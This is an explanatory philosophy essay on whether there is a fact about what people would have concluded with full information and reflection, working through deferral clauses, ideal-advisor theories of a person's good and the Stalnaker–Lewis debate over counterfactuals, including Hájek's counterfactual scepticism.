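# Is there a fact about what people would have concluded with full information and reflection?

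## What does an agreement ask when it defers to what its signatories would have concluded?

Some agreements, medical rules and ethical theories settle a question by what certain people would have concluded if they had known everything relevant and thought it through. A deferral clause is a term in an agreement that settles disputes about the agreement this way. Usually the signatories never reached the conclusion in question, and they may have died before anyone raised the issue. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact in such cases about what the signatories would have concluded.

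Suppose Ada and Ben own a distant region. They sign an agreement that leaves it "to persons" and appoint stewards to look after it. Long after both have died, the stewards meet a hive whose members have separate bodies and act separately but share one memory, so all of them remember whatever happens to any of them. If the members are persons, the region is theirs; otherwise, the stewards must keep it for someone else. Ada and Ben never thought about anything like the hive, but they did expect hard cases. They added a clause requiring the stewards to settle who counts as a person as the signatories would have concluded with full information and after reflection.

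### Why not write a definition?

Ada and Ben could have defined "person" as, say, "a living being with its own body and its own memory". The stewards would then have to turn the hive away, even if Ada and Ben had mentioned memory only to rule out trees. People who have met only one sort of person will write that sort's features into their definition, including features they never meant to require.

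Aristotle argues in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that legislators have to write laws in universal terms, but that on some matters no universal statement is correct. He blames this on the subject matter rather than the legislator. When a rule does not fit a case, he thinks it should be corrected to "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present", and what he would have enacted had he known. This is almost the same as Ada and Ben's clause, except that Aristotle's legislator gets the facts of the new case but no extra time to think about them.

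Rules of this form are still in force. The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances or inability to administer trust* says that a court may change the terms of a trust in circumstances its founder did not anticipate. The court must follow the founder's "probable intention" as far as practicable.

A drafter can also let a word take whatever meaning it has when the case comes up. The International Court of Justice (2009) read an 1858 treaty this way in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The treaty gave Costa Rica free navigation "for the purposes of commerce", and the court applied the present meaning of "commerce", a generic term whose meaning evolves. Stewards would find this easier to apply than a deferral clause, since they could observe how people around them use "person". But Ada and Ben would lose control. If the word had narrowed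 by then to cover only the stewards' own kin, or widened to cover rivers and companies, the gift would change with it. A deferral clause keeps the decision with the signatories and takes account of facts they lacked, provided there is a decision of theirs to find.

German courts faced this problem in a dispute over a pension. A savings bank had made a man its sole director under a 1936 contract that provided a pension in case of death or incapacity. The bank dismissed him in 1945 because of his National Socialist past, and he claimed a pension. The appeal court in Hamburg filled the gap in the contract by awarding him half of what he would have received for incapacity. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, reversed the award (*BGHZ 23, 282*, 1957). It held that a court must in principle ascertain what the parties would have stipulated had they foreseen the later events. But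 after a change in the political situation or the legal ethos, the parties' intention may give no answer, because they formed it under entirely different conditions. The judges decided that this was such a case, and added that it seemed out of the question that the bank would have granted a pension to a healthy man of forty-one in these circumstances.

Those two remarks are difficult to reconcile, because if the intention of 1936 did not extend to 1945, it is unclear how anyone could know what the bank would have refused. The second remark makes better sense as a view about what a savings bank can reasonably be expected to pay. Sajnovits (2026), in *Lückenschließung zwischen Gesetz und Vertrag* ("filling gaps between statute and contract"), argues that German courts now generally fill gaps by applying normative standards and no longer try to reconstruct a subjective "hypothetical will". Ada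 and Ben's stewards could likewise read their clause as an instruction to decide sensibly. But then it would make no difference who had signed, whereas the clause, read literally, is about what these two people would have come to think.

### The same form in theories of a person's good

Since the nineteenth century, moral philosophers have also used this form to say what is good for someone. A person's actual wants are a poor guide to that. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to drink what looks like a glass of water but is bleach. An obvious fix is to ask what the person would want if they knew it was bleach.

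Sidgwick developed an account of a person's good in stages in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so he must imagine the consequences vividly as well as know them. It also isn't enough that he never regrets his choice, because some choices change what people want and leave them content with less, as with the man who lives until death "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something better. Sidgwick therefore based the standard on what the person would want at the moment of choosing. Taking his future as a whole, a man's good is whatever he "would now desire and seek on the whole" if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick thought this definition could be stated entirely in terms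 of actual or hypothetical facts, with no judgment of value. But he also found it closer to common sense to treat the desire for one's own good as having rational authority, which brings a norm back in.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) took the idea from Sidgwick and applied it to whole plans of life. A person's rational plan is the one they would have "decided upon as the outcome of careful reflection", after reviewing what carrying out each plan would be like in light of all the relevant facts. This imagined person makes no errors of reasoning, has no misconceptions about what they really want, and knows the consequences completely. Actual people fall short of this, and Rawls accepted that they often do not know which plan is rational for them. He could describe this shortfall purely as ignorance because he also assumed that the person can compare any two plans and either prefer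 one or be indifferent between them. Given that assumption, there could hardly fail to be an answer.

A third version, from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), distinguishes an actual person, A, from A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and faultless reasoning about means and ends. The test is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were to find himself in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their needs differ. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that someone who already knows when every film starts has no wish to look up the times. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids. A person's good, roughly, is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he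 were doing".

Lonnie is an easy case because he is dehydrated whether or not anybody imagines a better-informed Lonnie. Railton held that such underlying facts ground the person's interest, and that A+'s verdict only reflects them. It is less clear what underlying fact would play this role when the question is whether members of a hive are persons.

Railton himself raised the worry that A+ might not be definite enough to have determinate wants, and offered two replies in a footnote. First, people seem to have fairly definite answers about how a small change in belief would change someone's desires. A large change is a series of small ones, so the answers might extend all the way to A+, if the order of the changes makes no difference. Second, desires tend to vary with beliefs, so fixing everything A+ believes might largely fix what he wants, if the description of A+ does fix his beliefs.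 Railton called each condition a big "if". Zhuang (2025) raises a new objection to the account in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

All three theories produce a desire or a plan, whereas the stewards want a judgment about who counts as a person. The form is otherwise the same. It also appears in medicine, where "substituted judgment" means deciding as an incapacitated patient would have decided, and in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at.

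### The parts of the question

The stewards want to know whether this sentence is true: "If Ada and Ben had had full information and had reflected, they would have concluded that the hive's members are persons." This is a counterfactual, a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case." A is its antecedent and C its consequent. A rival counterfactual with the same antecedent says that Ada and Ben would have concluded that the members are not persons. The stewards can get a verdict from the clause only if one of the two is true.

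Philosophers usually explain the truth of counterfactuals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Only some worlds matter to a given counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a glass that nobody dropped. Someone who wonders what would have happened if it had fallen thinks about worlds much like this one apart from the fall, and ignores worlds in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around the glass or a wizard has made it unbreakable. The closest worlds are the ones where the antecedent holds and which otherwise differ least from the actual world. On the most popular analysis, "if the glass had fallen, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in all of the closest worlds.

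For the stewards, then, the closest worlds are those in which Ada and Ben learn about the hive, think it over, and are otherwise the people they were. A world where the hive bribes Ben is too far off to count. Other cases are harder to judge because what we hold fixed can change with the topic of conversation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in command during the Korean War. It sounds right that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we have his ruthlessness in mind, but also that he would have used catapults if we have his knowledge of weapons in mind. Ada's case raises the same difficulty. She grew up among people who assumed that each mind has its own memories, and the stewards must decide whether she keeps that assumption or full information removes it.

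An idealization is a change that one imagines in a person before counting their judgment. Ada and Ben's clause contains two kinds. "With full information" describes a state the signatories are to be in, however they got there, while "after reflection" describes a process they are to go through. In a note to their essay, Muehlhauser and Williamson draw a similar line between an "idealized" person, who simply has certain perfections, and an "extrapolated" one, who is what the actual person would become by going through certain changes, though for convenience they then use "idealized" for both. Drafters tend to treat the two as one, as Ada and Ben did, because they assume that both lead to the same conclusion.

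### Unknown or indeterminate

If the newcomers had been a shipload of human settlers, Ada and Ben would have counted them as persons. The stewards know this without consulting an archive.

Suppose, in the hive case, that Ada and Ben had believed all their adult lives that anyone who can be wronged separately from others is a person. They worked this out in long letters to each other, which were destroyed in a fire. There may well be an answer here that the stewards do not have. Finding a copy of the letters would at least bring the stewards closer to it.

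Suppose instead that there was no fire. The stewards have every letter, the testimony of everyone who knew Ada and Ben, and even a complete physical record of both brains on the day they signed. They know everything there is to know about the pair, and it still does not settle what the two would have concluded. In that case the counterfactual is indeterminate, meaning that it is neither true nor false.

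Better evidence about Ada and Ben helps only when the answer exists and the stewards do not know it. It doesn't help in the case of the settlers, where the stewards have nothing left to learn, or in the case of the complete archive, where there is nothing more to find. But stewards who search without success can't tell whether the answer is unknown or doesn't exist. If they wrongly believe there is an answer, they may search for generations and eventually mistake a stray remark of Ben's for it. If they wrongly believe there is none, they will give up on a conclusion that the signatories had every right to see carried out. Those who draft and defend such standards mostly write as though there is always an answer. The word "probable" in Maine's statute suits a founder whose intention is uncertain, and when Rawls discusses not knowing one's rational plan, he assumes that there is one.

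There can be a fact about what the signatories would have concluded even if it doesn't settle their question. If Ada and Ben would both have called the hive a borderline case, then that is what they would have concluded. If Ada would have said yes and Ben no, there is still a fact about what each would have concluded, and the clause fails only because it presupposes a joint conclusion. Similarly, Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which would make A's good plural but not unclear. Indeterminacy goes further, because it leaves no fact even about whether Ada and Ben would have called the case borderline, disagreed or made up their minds.

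An answer could fail to exist in five ways:

- Several worlds may be equally close, and Ada and Ben may accept the hive's members as persons in some of them and reject them in others.
- Their reflection may involve chance, so that asking where it would have ended is like asking how a fair coin would have landed when nobody tossed it.
- There may be nothing in the actual world, in their characters or anywhere else, that makes either counterfactual true.
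- The antecedent may be impossible, because nobody could have full information, and then there is no possible world in which to look for their conclusion.
- The conclusion may depend on the procedure, such as the order in which they take up the facts or the length of time they spend on them, and the clause does not fix the procedure.

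## How do Stalnaker and Lewis decide whether a counterfactual is true?

Robert Stalnaker published one of the two best-known theories of counterfactuals in 1968, and David Lewis responded with the other in 1973. Both evaluate a counterfactual by considering worlds where the antecedent is true and that otherwise resemble the actual world. They disagree about what happens when two such worlds resemble it equally. The stewards face this problem if Ada and Ben accept the hive's members as persons in one of the closest worlds and refuse them in another.

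### Stalnaker's single world

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how people decide whether to believe a conditional. Extending a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he proposed adding the antecedent to your beliefs for the sake of argument, making whatever changes consistency requires, and then seeing whether the consequent is true. His example was the opinion survey item "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." Being sure that the Chinese will stay out is no reason to answer "true". Someone can also answer "true" without thinking that China's entry would cause the United States to use nuclear weapons, since they may expect it to do so whatever China does.

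That tells us when to believe a conditional but not when one is true, because truth shouldn't depend on what a particular person believes. So Stalnaker replaced the adjusted set of beliefs with a possible world, the one that departs least from the actual world among those where A holds. "If A, would C" is true if C holds in that world, and false if it doesn't.

To make this exact, he introduced a selection function, f, which takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns one world, f(A, w). The conditional is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). The function has to meet four conditions:

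- A is true in the selected world.
- The function returns an "absurd" world, where everything is true, only if A is impossible.
- If A is already true at w, the function returns w itself.
- If B is true in the world selected for A, and A is true in the world selected for B, these are the same world.

Many functions meet all four conditions, and they can select different worlds for the same antecedent. Stalnaker did not think the meaning of "if" would narrow them down to one. He left the choice to context, and compared it to how context settles which people a speaker means by "everyone".

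Stalnaker's view was that we can have evidence about a world that doesn't exist because we pick out such worlds by their similarity to ours. Someone who wonders what would have happened if they had asked for a raise yesterday is thinking of a world with the same boss, who has the same habits and the same history up to yesterday. The boss's secretary knows what mood he was in, and his mood is the same in both worlds, so she has evidence about how he would have responded. Ada and Ben's letters would be evidence of this kind if the stewards had them.

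### Ties, and worlds that get closer without end

Lewis objected that nothing guarantees a single closest world. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, which reprints his 1973 paper, he used Quine's example of supposing that Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. In one candidate for the closest world both are French, and in another both are Italian. Something might favour one of these, for example if Verdi had nearly settled in France and Bizet had never come close to settling in Italy. But Lewis wrote that "we can count on no such luck", and if the tie stands, there is no closest world where they are compatriots. An analysis that asks what holds at the closest world, if there is one, then makes every counterfactual with this antecedent true, including Lewis's example that the two would have been Ukrainian.

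Uniqueness is the assumption that there is never more than one closest world. Lewis's first repair was to drop it and require C to hold in every closest A-world. The results seem about right: it is false that Bizet and Verdi would both have been French, and false that they would both have been Italian, but true that they would have been both French or both Italian.

The repair still assumes that there is at least one closest world, which Lewis called the Limit Assumption. He rejected this too. Suppose he had been over seven feet tall. For any world where he exceeds seven feet by some amount, there is another where he exceeds it by half as much, which is nearer to his actual height, and so on without end. If none of these worlds is closest, anything holds in "every closest world", so it would be true that if Lewis had been over seven feet tall, he would have bumped his head on the sky. He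 allowed that there may be a closest world in some cases. For example, a difference in a single gene might have produced one particular height over seven feet, while any height between that and seven feet would have taken differences in many genes.

On Lewis's final truth condition, "If A, would C" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. (It is also vacuously true if A is impossible.) For example, if Lewis had been over seven feet tall, he would have been under eight, because a world where he is 7.1 feet tall is closer than any world where he is eight feet or taller. The condition does not mention closest worlds, but when there are closest worlds where A holds, it is equivalent to requiring C to hold in all of them.

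Without the Limit Assumption, Lewis's condition implies that if he had been over seven feet tall, he would have been under 7.1 feet, under 7.01 feet, under 7.001 feet and so on. Each of these counterfactuals is true on his condition, but there is no possible world where he is over seven feet tall and under all of those heights. In *Talking about worlds*, Mandelkern cites Hans Herzberger's result that the Limit Assumption is equivalent to the claim that everything that would be true, if some possible thing were the case, is consistent. Mandelkern finds that claim very plausible and considers it sufficient reason to accept the assumption, even if the assumption looks odd as a thesis about worlds.

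A similar problem could arise if a clause asked what Ada and Ben would have concluded if they had thought about personhood for longer than they did. If the length of their thinking counts towards closeness, then the less extra time they spend thinking, the closer the possible world. On Lewis's condition, it is then true that they would have thought for less than a minute longer. A drafter who wants years of reflection needs to specify the years in the antecedent.

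### What makes one world closer than another

We can't change only the antecedent and hold everything else fixed. Lewis pointed out that if Caesar never crosses the Rubicon, something else must also be different, perhaps his ambitions, the orders in his camp, or the sound of the oars. So we have to weigh differences against each other, as we do when we judge which of two cities is more like Paris. Lewis admitted that this weighing is imprecise, and thought it should be, because counterfactuals are imprecise in the same way.

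Kit Fine objected that closeness, understood this way, gives the wrong answers. His example was "If Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear holocaust would have followed", which we can easily imagine being true. But a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world where a nuclear holocaust follows, so the sentence should be false on Lewis's theory.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that the similarity that matters for counterfactuals need not be the similarity that strikes us first. He imagined that the button works perfectly and that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that two worlds which obey them are either alike at all times or never exactly alike. He then compared several worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

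- History matches the actual world until just before the press. A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to the actual laws, and after that everything runs lawfully to the holocaust.
- There is no violation of the laws at all, but then this world has to differ from ours throughout the past.
- A second small violation makes the signal vanish. There is no holocaust, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the click is on the tape and there is less gin in the bottle.
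- A vast and varied miracle removes every trace of what he did, and from then on the world matches ours exactly.

If Fine's sentence is true, the world with the small violation and the holocaust must be the closest of these. Lewis worked out what priorities would make it so:

1. Above all, avoid big, widespread and diverse violations of law.
2. Next, make the region of perfect match in particular facts as large as possible.
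3. Next, avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, even where we care about them a great deal.

He was unsure whether the weight in the fourth rule should be little or none, since different examples seemed to call for different answers.

Lewis meant the ranking to explain why the future depends on what happens now while the past ordinarily does not. An argument can lead people to drop this assumption for a while. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis called this kind of reasoning back-tracking. He thought that some conversations make it legitimate, but that we soon return to holding the past fixed.

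A steward could back-track without noticing. Suppose Ben never reconsidered anything, and someone argues that if he had reflected on the hive, he would have to have been a more open-minded man, and a more open-minded man would have welcomed it. By the ordinary standard, Ben keeps his upbringing and his stubbornness, and reflects anyway because of some small departure from what actually happened shortly beforehand. This gives the verdict of the man who signed the agreement, while the back-tracking argument substitutes the verdict of somebody nicer.

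Beyond that, the ranking may not help the stewards much. Lewis said that we have to use what we already know about counterfactuals to find the right kind of similarity, not the reverse. We start out knowing, or thinking we know, what would have happened in the Nixon case, but nobody starts out knowing what Ada and Ben would have concluded about the hive. Philosophers also dispute whether the ranking achieves its original purpose. Elga (2000) argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it fails to make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, and Alan Hájek rejects the appeal to similarity altogether.

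The ranking also leaves many ties. Lewis more or less expected this, since he wrote that the transition from the actual past to the imagined present might go in a variety of ways. In one world, w1, a trader tells Ada and Ben about the hive over dinner, and they talk it through and conclude that its members are persons. In another, w2, a letter brings the same news, each broods on it alone, and they conclude the opposite. Both worlds match our past for equally long, and each requires one small departure. It is hard to see what would make either world closer to ours than the other.

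This tie differs from the problem of Caesar in Korea, which Lewis explained by saying that different contexts require different standards of similarity. Stalnaker likewise held that the purpose of an assertion and the speaker's beliefs can affect which selection function is right. Two stewards who disagree because only one holds Ada's assumptions about memory fixed could settle their dispute by agreeing on a standard. In the case of w1 and w2, the worlds are still tied even though the stewards have agreed on a standard.

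### Conditional excluded middle

Stalnaker's theory implies conditional excluded middle, the principle that one of "if A, would C" and "if A, would not C" is always true. If A is possible, the function selects a world where A holds. C either holds in that world, which makes "if A, would C" true, or fails there, which makes "if A, would not C" true. Gabriel Uzquiano, in the textbook chapter *Conditionals*, derives a companion principle, which implies that if a coin would have landed heads or tails, then either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails. Lewis rejected both principles. On his view, Quine's composers would have been both French or both Italian, but it doesn't follow that one of "they would have been both French" and "they would have been both Italian" is true.

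Lewis admitted that his position sounds bad in English. He has to say that it is not the case that the composers would both have been French, and also not the case that they would not both have been. This sounds like a contradiction, because we normally deny a counterfactual by denying its consequent. Stalnaker noted that we contradict "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that if Kennedy were alive today, we would so be in it. His theory explains why, because when there is only one world to consider, denying the counterfactual is equivalent to denying its consequent. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis. He thinks a counterfactual seems like it could be neither true nor false only because we confuse these two denials.

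Lewis also thought that "might" gives English a good way to deny a whole counterfactual. If someone claims that the composers would both have been French, we can reply that they might not have been. He proposed that "if A, might C" is true exactly when "if A, would not C" is false, an equivalence known as duality.

Duality and conditional excluded middle can't both be right. Suppose a coin nobody tossed might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. By duality, it is false that it would not have landed heads. By conditional excluded middle, it would therefore have landed heads. So if both principles held, "might" would imply "would", which is absurd.

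Mandelkern argues that duality is the one to give up. Mark is holding a fair coin and doesn't flip it. Jack says, "If Mark had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads." Sue says, "If Mark had flipped the coin, it might have landed tails." Most people think there is a 50 per cent chance that what Jack said is true, and a chance close to 100 per cent that what Sue said is true. But according to duality, Jack and Sue have contradicted each other, so the two figures should add up to 100 per cent rather than about 150.

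A defender of duality could say that people misinterpret the question about Jack. On this view, they are reporting that there is a 50 per cent chance of heads if Mark flips the coin, which doesn't commit them to any view of how likely Jack's sentence is to be true. Mandelkern replies that the question was about the chance that what Jack said is true, and that it would be strange if people could not think about that. Others have told him that they can hear Jack's claim as certainly false, especially with the stress on "would". He asks them to compare the fair coin with a coin that has two tails. Jack is obviously wrong about the two-tailed coin, and the fair coin seems quite different. Mandelkern's argument requires only that 50 per cent is a reasonable answer, since duality implies that anyone who gives that answer and also gives Sue's claim nearly 100 per cent is irrational.

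This is good evidence about coins, but it less clearly extends to the composers, because nobody has a figure for the chance that they would have been French. In *Consequences of conditional excluded middle*, Jeremy Goodman defends the principle without restriction, but notes that someone could accept it only where there are such definite chances and agree with Quine about Bizet and Verdi. The stewards' question seems more like the one about the composers than the one about the coin.

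Sentences about groups provide further evidence for conditional excluded middle. "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" seems to mean the same as "every student would have failed if they had goofed off", as conditional excluded middle predicts. Duality wrongly predicts that the first sentence means only that each student might have failed. If the teacher had planned to toss a coin for each student who goofed off, each might have failed, but we couldn't conclude that none would have passed. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz attribute the recent gain in popularity of conditional excluded middle to evidence like this, in which "not" seems to move freely past "would", and they re-examine the case for the principle.

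The linguist Kai von Fintel offers another explanation, on which a speaker who says "if A, would C" assumes that C is true in all the relevant worlds or in none of them. As long as that assumption holds, one of the two opposite counterfactuals is true, so the principle looks valid whenever anyone has occasion to use it. Goodman replies that "I don't know" is a natural answer when someone asks how the coin would have landed, but a bad answer when someone asks whether the king of France is bald, because that question presupposes that there is a king. If the question about the coin also presupposed something false, "I don't know" would sound just as bad in answer to it.

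### Supervaluation, and two iron spheres

Someone who accepts conditional excluded middle still has to explain how to evaluate a counterfactual when worlds tie. In *A Defense of Conditional Excluded Middle* (1981), Stalnaker did so using supervaluation, a method that Bas van Fraassen had developed for other purposes. When nothing settles which of several worlds to select, we consider all the admissible selections. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate. "They would both have been French" holds if we select the French world and fails if we select the Italian one, so it is indeterminate, and so is "they would not both have been French". But "either they would both have been French or they would not both have been" holds on either selection, so it is true.

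Lewis had described this compromise himself in 1973. He thought it handled ties about as well as his own theory did, for anyone willing to accept sentences that are neither true nor false. But he objected to its consequences for "might". Under the compromise, denying "would" still amounts to asserting "would not", so its defender can't accept duality and needs another account of what "might" means. Lewis doubted that one would be easy to find. Mandelkern and Goodman think one can be given by treating "might" as a separate word with its own meaning, which combines with the conditional.

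Mandelkern observes that the percentages people give for the coin are hard to reconcile with supervaluation. If "it would have landed heads" is indeterminate, we know it isn't true, so it is odd to give it a 50 per cent chance of being true. The percentages fit better with a view he credits to John Hawthorne, on which one of the two counterfactuals is true but we don't know which, and perhaps can't. This view keeps Stalnaker's single selected world, but we can't point to anything that selects it.

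Goodman's paper shows how much a believer in conditional excluded middle may have to accept. Imagine a universe that contains only two exactly similar iron spheres orbiting each other. Max Black used this case in 1952 to argue that two things can share all their qualitative properties, roughly those we can describe without mentioning any particular individual. Suppose that one sphere had been heavier than the other. By conditional excluded middle, each sphere either would or would not have been the heavier. Since they could not both have been the heavier or both have failed to be, exactly one of the spheres is such that it would have been the heavier one, and this is a qualitative difference between them.

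If that is right, Black was wrong to think the spheres are exactly alike. This also threatens physicalism, at least in the form Goodman considers, because the spheres differ despite being physically identical. Supervaluation helps a little, since it lets us say it is indeterminate which sphere would have been heavier. But we still can't say the spheres are alike, because it is still true that one of them has the property and the other lacks it.

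Goodman accepts all this. He grants that it may seem arbitrary that one sphere rather than the other would have been heavier. But it also seems arbitrary to say that a borderline case is bald, or that he isn't, and most of us still accept that he is either bald or not bald. Goodman writes that rejecting the principle to save physicalism "smacks of wishful thinking". Black had already considered a similar move and was unimpressed. He said we could speak of the first daisy on the lawn that a child would pick if a child came along, but that this doesn't distinguish any daisy from the others. One could side with Black about the daisies, or object that linguistic evidence about "would" is weak support for a conclusion about what there is in an otherwise empty universe.

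### What the stewards learn from a tie

Suppose w1 and w2 are the only closest worlds, so Ada and Ben say yes in one and no in the other. The theories imply the following.

| Sentence | Lewis | Stalnaker with supervaluation | A single selected world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They would have said yes" | False | Indeterminate | True if the selected world is w1, otherwise false |
| "They would have said no" | False | Indeterminate | True if the selected world is w2, otherwise false |
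| "Either they would have said yes or they would have said no" | False | True | True |
| "They would have given one answer or the other" | True | True | True |

A steward who follows Lewis can stop looking for the signatories' answer once it is clear that the worlds are tied. Both counterfactuals are then false, and the steward can truthfully report only that Ada and Ben might have accepted the hive and might have refused it. The report needs careful wording, because "It is false that they would have accepted you" will sound to the hive like "they would have refused you", and a later steward who finds only the first sentence in the records may well turn the hive away.

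Supervaluation doesn't produce a verdict either. As Lewis pointed out, it makes a counterfactual true exactly when the analysis that looks at every closest world does. When the closest worlds disagree, Lewis calls the counterfactual false, while Stalnaker calls it neither true nor false. This difference could matter if the agreement has a default rule. A rule that admits newcomers only if the signatories would have accepted them keeps the hive out on both theories. But a rule that turns newcomers away only if it is false that the signatories would have accepted them keeps the hive out on Lewis's theory and lets it in on Stalnaker's.

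Under supervaluation, the third sentence in the table, "Either they would have said yes or they would have said no", is true only because it holds whichever world we select. Stewards who use this method also have to be careful not to treat the sentence as a reason to search the archive for which answer it would have been, because there is nothing further to find.

If a single world is selected, one of the two counterfactuals is true, but the stewards have no way of finding out which. The worlds w1 and w2 match the actual past equally well, so nothing in the letters or the brain records favours one over the other. If the stewards choose an answer anyway, they will be guessing, though their guess may be right. They could also ask how likely each answer is, as people do with Mark's coin. They would know the odds for a fair coin, but with Ada and Ben they would need some reason to think one conclusion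 more likely than the other, and the tie between w1 and w2 doesn't give them one.

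## Are most counterfactuals false?

Alan Hájek, in his draft book *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that nearly every counterfactual people assert has a problem like the tie between w1 and w2, even when it concerns something much less strange than the hive. He asks us to imagine a transcript of all the counterfactuals that anyone has ever spoken or written, including plenty like "if I had jumped, I would have come down". He thinks most of them are false, not merely unknown or indeterminate, a view known as counterfactual scepticism.

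If he is right, it isn't even true that Ada and Ben would have counted a shipload of human settlers as persons. Read strictly, a clause that admits newcomers only if the signatories would have accepted them would then admit almost nobody.

### An untossed coin

Suppose a coin toss is a matter of chance, so nothing beforehand fixes how the coin lands. Hájek borrows a story about such a coin from Stalnaker. Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss it, and somebody runs off with it before they can look. One is convinced it landed heads and the other tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In a second version, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason to think one of them must be right this time. Hájek goes further and says they are both wrong. If some fact had guaranteed that the coin would land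 heads, the toss would not have been a matter of chance.

David Lewis would agree about a fair coin. Hájek's next step is to argue that bias makes no difference. Suppose the coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads each time. It is tempting to say that this coin would have landed heads, on the principle that if an outcome would have had a high enough chance, it would have happened. Now suppose that someone had tossed the coin 100 million times:

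1. By the principle, it would have landed heads on the first toss. It would also have landed heads on the second, the third and every other toss, since the chance is the same each time.
2. If it would have landed heads on the first toss, and would have landed heads on the second, then it would have landed heads on both. By repeating this step, we can conclude that it would have landed heads all 100 million times.
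3. The chance of that is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 100 million times, which is about 3.7 in 10<sup>44</sup>. So the chance of at least one tails is extremely close to 1, and by the same principle there would have been at least one tails.

The second and third conclusions contradict each other. On average, 100 million tosses of this coin would produce a hundred tails. We have to give up either the principle about high chances or agglomeration, the rule used in the second step. Stalnaker and Lewis both accept agglomeration, and it is hard to see how it could fail. If one thing would have happened, and another would have happened in the same circumstances, surely both would have. So Hájek rejects the principle about high chances.

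Raising the standard for a "high" chance doesn't help. Suppose the standard is 0.999 and a lottery has 2,000 tickets. Each ticket has a 0.9995 chance of losing, so each ticket would have lost, and by agglomeration they would all have lost. But one of them would have won. For any standard short of certainty, there is a possible lottery large enough to cause this problem.

Hájek also argues from "might". If the coin might have landed tails, he says, it is false that it would have landed heads. He accepts Lewis's duality, but he needs only the weaker claim that "it might have landed tails" and "it would have landed heads" can't both be true. Mandelkern's example of Jack and Sue counts against even the weaker claim. The argument from the biased coin is more secure, since it doesn't use "might".

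Hájek thinks that chance affects nearly all counterfactuals, not just those about coins. Under quantum mechanics, a person who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down, and a billiard ball has a minute chance of passing straight through the ball it should have struck. Often everyday events are enough. If someone had let go of a cup, a gust of wind might have lifted it, or a friend might have caught it. And if the settlers had arrived, Ada might have had a stroke that changed her personality before she gave her opinion of them.

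### If nothing happens by chance

Suppose instead that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later. Dorothy Edgington, quoted in Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), doubts that even then there is a fact about how the coin would have landed. Deterministic laws give a definite result only from a definite starting point, and "you tossed the coin" doesn't specify one. There are countless ways to toss a coin, which differ in the force of the thumb and the height of the hand, and some lead to heads while others lead to tails.

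The draft book has a simpler example that doesn't involve chance. A thin glass breaks wherever anything strikes it, except for one small tough spot on its base. Hájek thinks it is false that the glass would have broken if something had struck it, because something might have struck the tough spot. The antecedent covers some cases in which the glass survives.

Hájek gives a similar diagnosis of "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", which he and nearly everyone he has asked consider false. A theory based on similarity could easily make it true. If it would take a smaller change to get us to Rome than to Baghdad, then we are in Rome in all the closest worlds where the antecedent is true. He thinks this shows that it is a mistake to look only at the closest worlds, because we also need to consider less close ways the antecedent could have come true.

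Hájek's most striking example uses Lewis's own ranking, which puts a high priority on matching the actual past exactly for as long as possible. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year. A world where he clicks them in December matches the actual world for longer than one where he clicks them in March, and a world where he waits until the last moment of the year matches it for longest. So by Lewis's ranking, if he had clicked his fingers at some time last year, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve. The same goes for everyone else who didn't click their fingers last year.

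Ada and Ben's clause doesn't say when they are to learn about the hive. On Lewis's ranking, they would have learned about it as late as they could while still having time to reflect. The stewards would then have to defer to what Ada and Ben would have concluded on their deathbeds, though nothing in the agreement suggests that they wanted this. We can avoid this odd result by considering all the times at which they could have learned about the hive, but that adds many more ways for them to reach different conclusions.

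### Conditional chance in place of similarity

Hájek proposes to drop similarity and use chance instead. "If A, would C" is true, on his account, exactly when

ch<sub>t</sub>(C | A) = 1.

The left-hand side is the conditional chance of C given A, which is how likely C is on the supposition that A happens. The subscript *t* gives the time at which we measure the chance. Chances change over time, and by now the chance that anybody tossed the coin yesterday is zero. So we use a time shortly before A would have happened, when A could still have happened or not. Hájek adds that this time should not be too close to A. When we wonder what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button, we imagine him deciding to press it and walking over to it, not his arm suddenly lunging at it.

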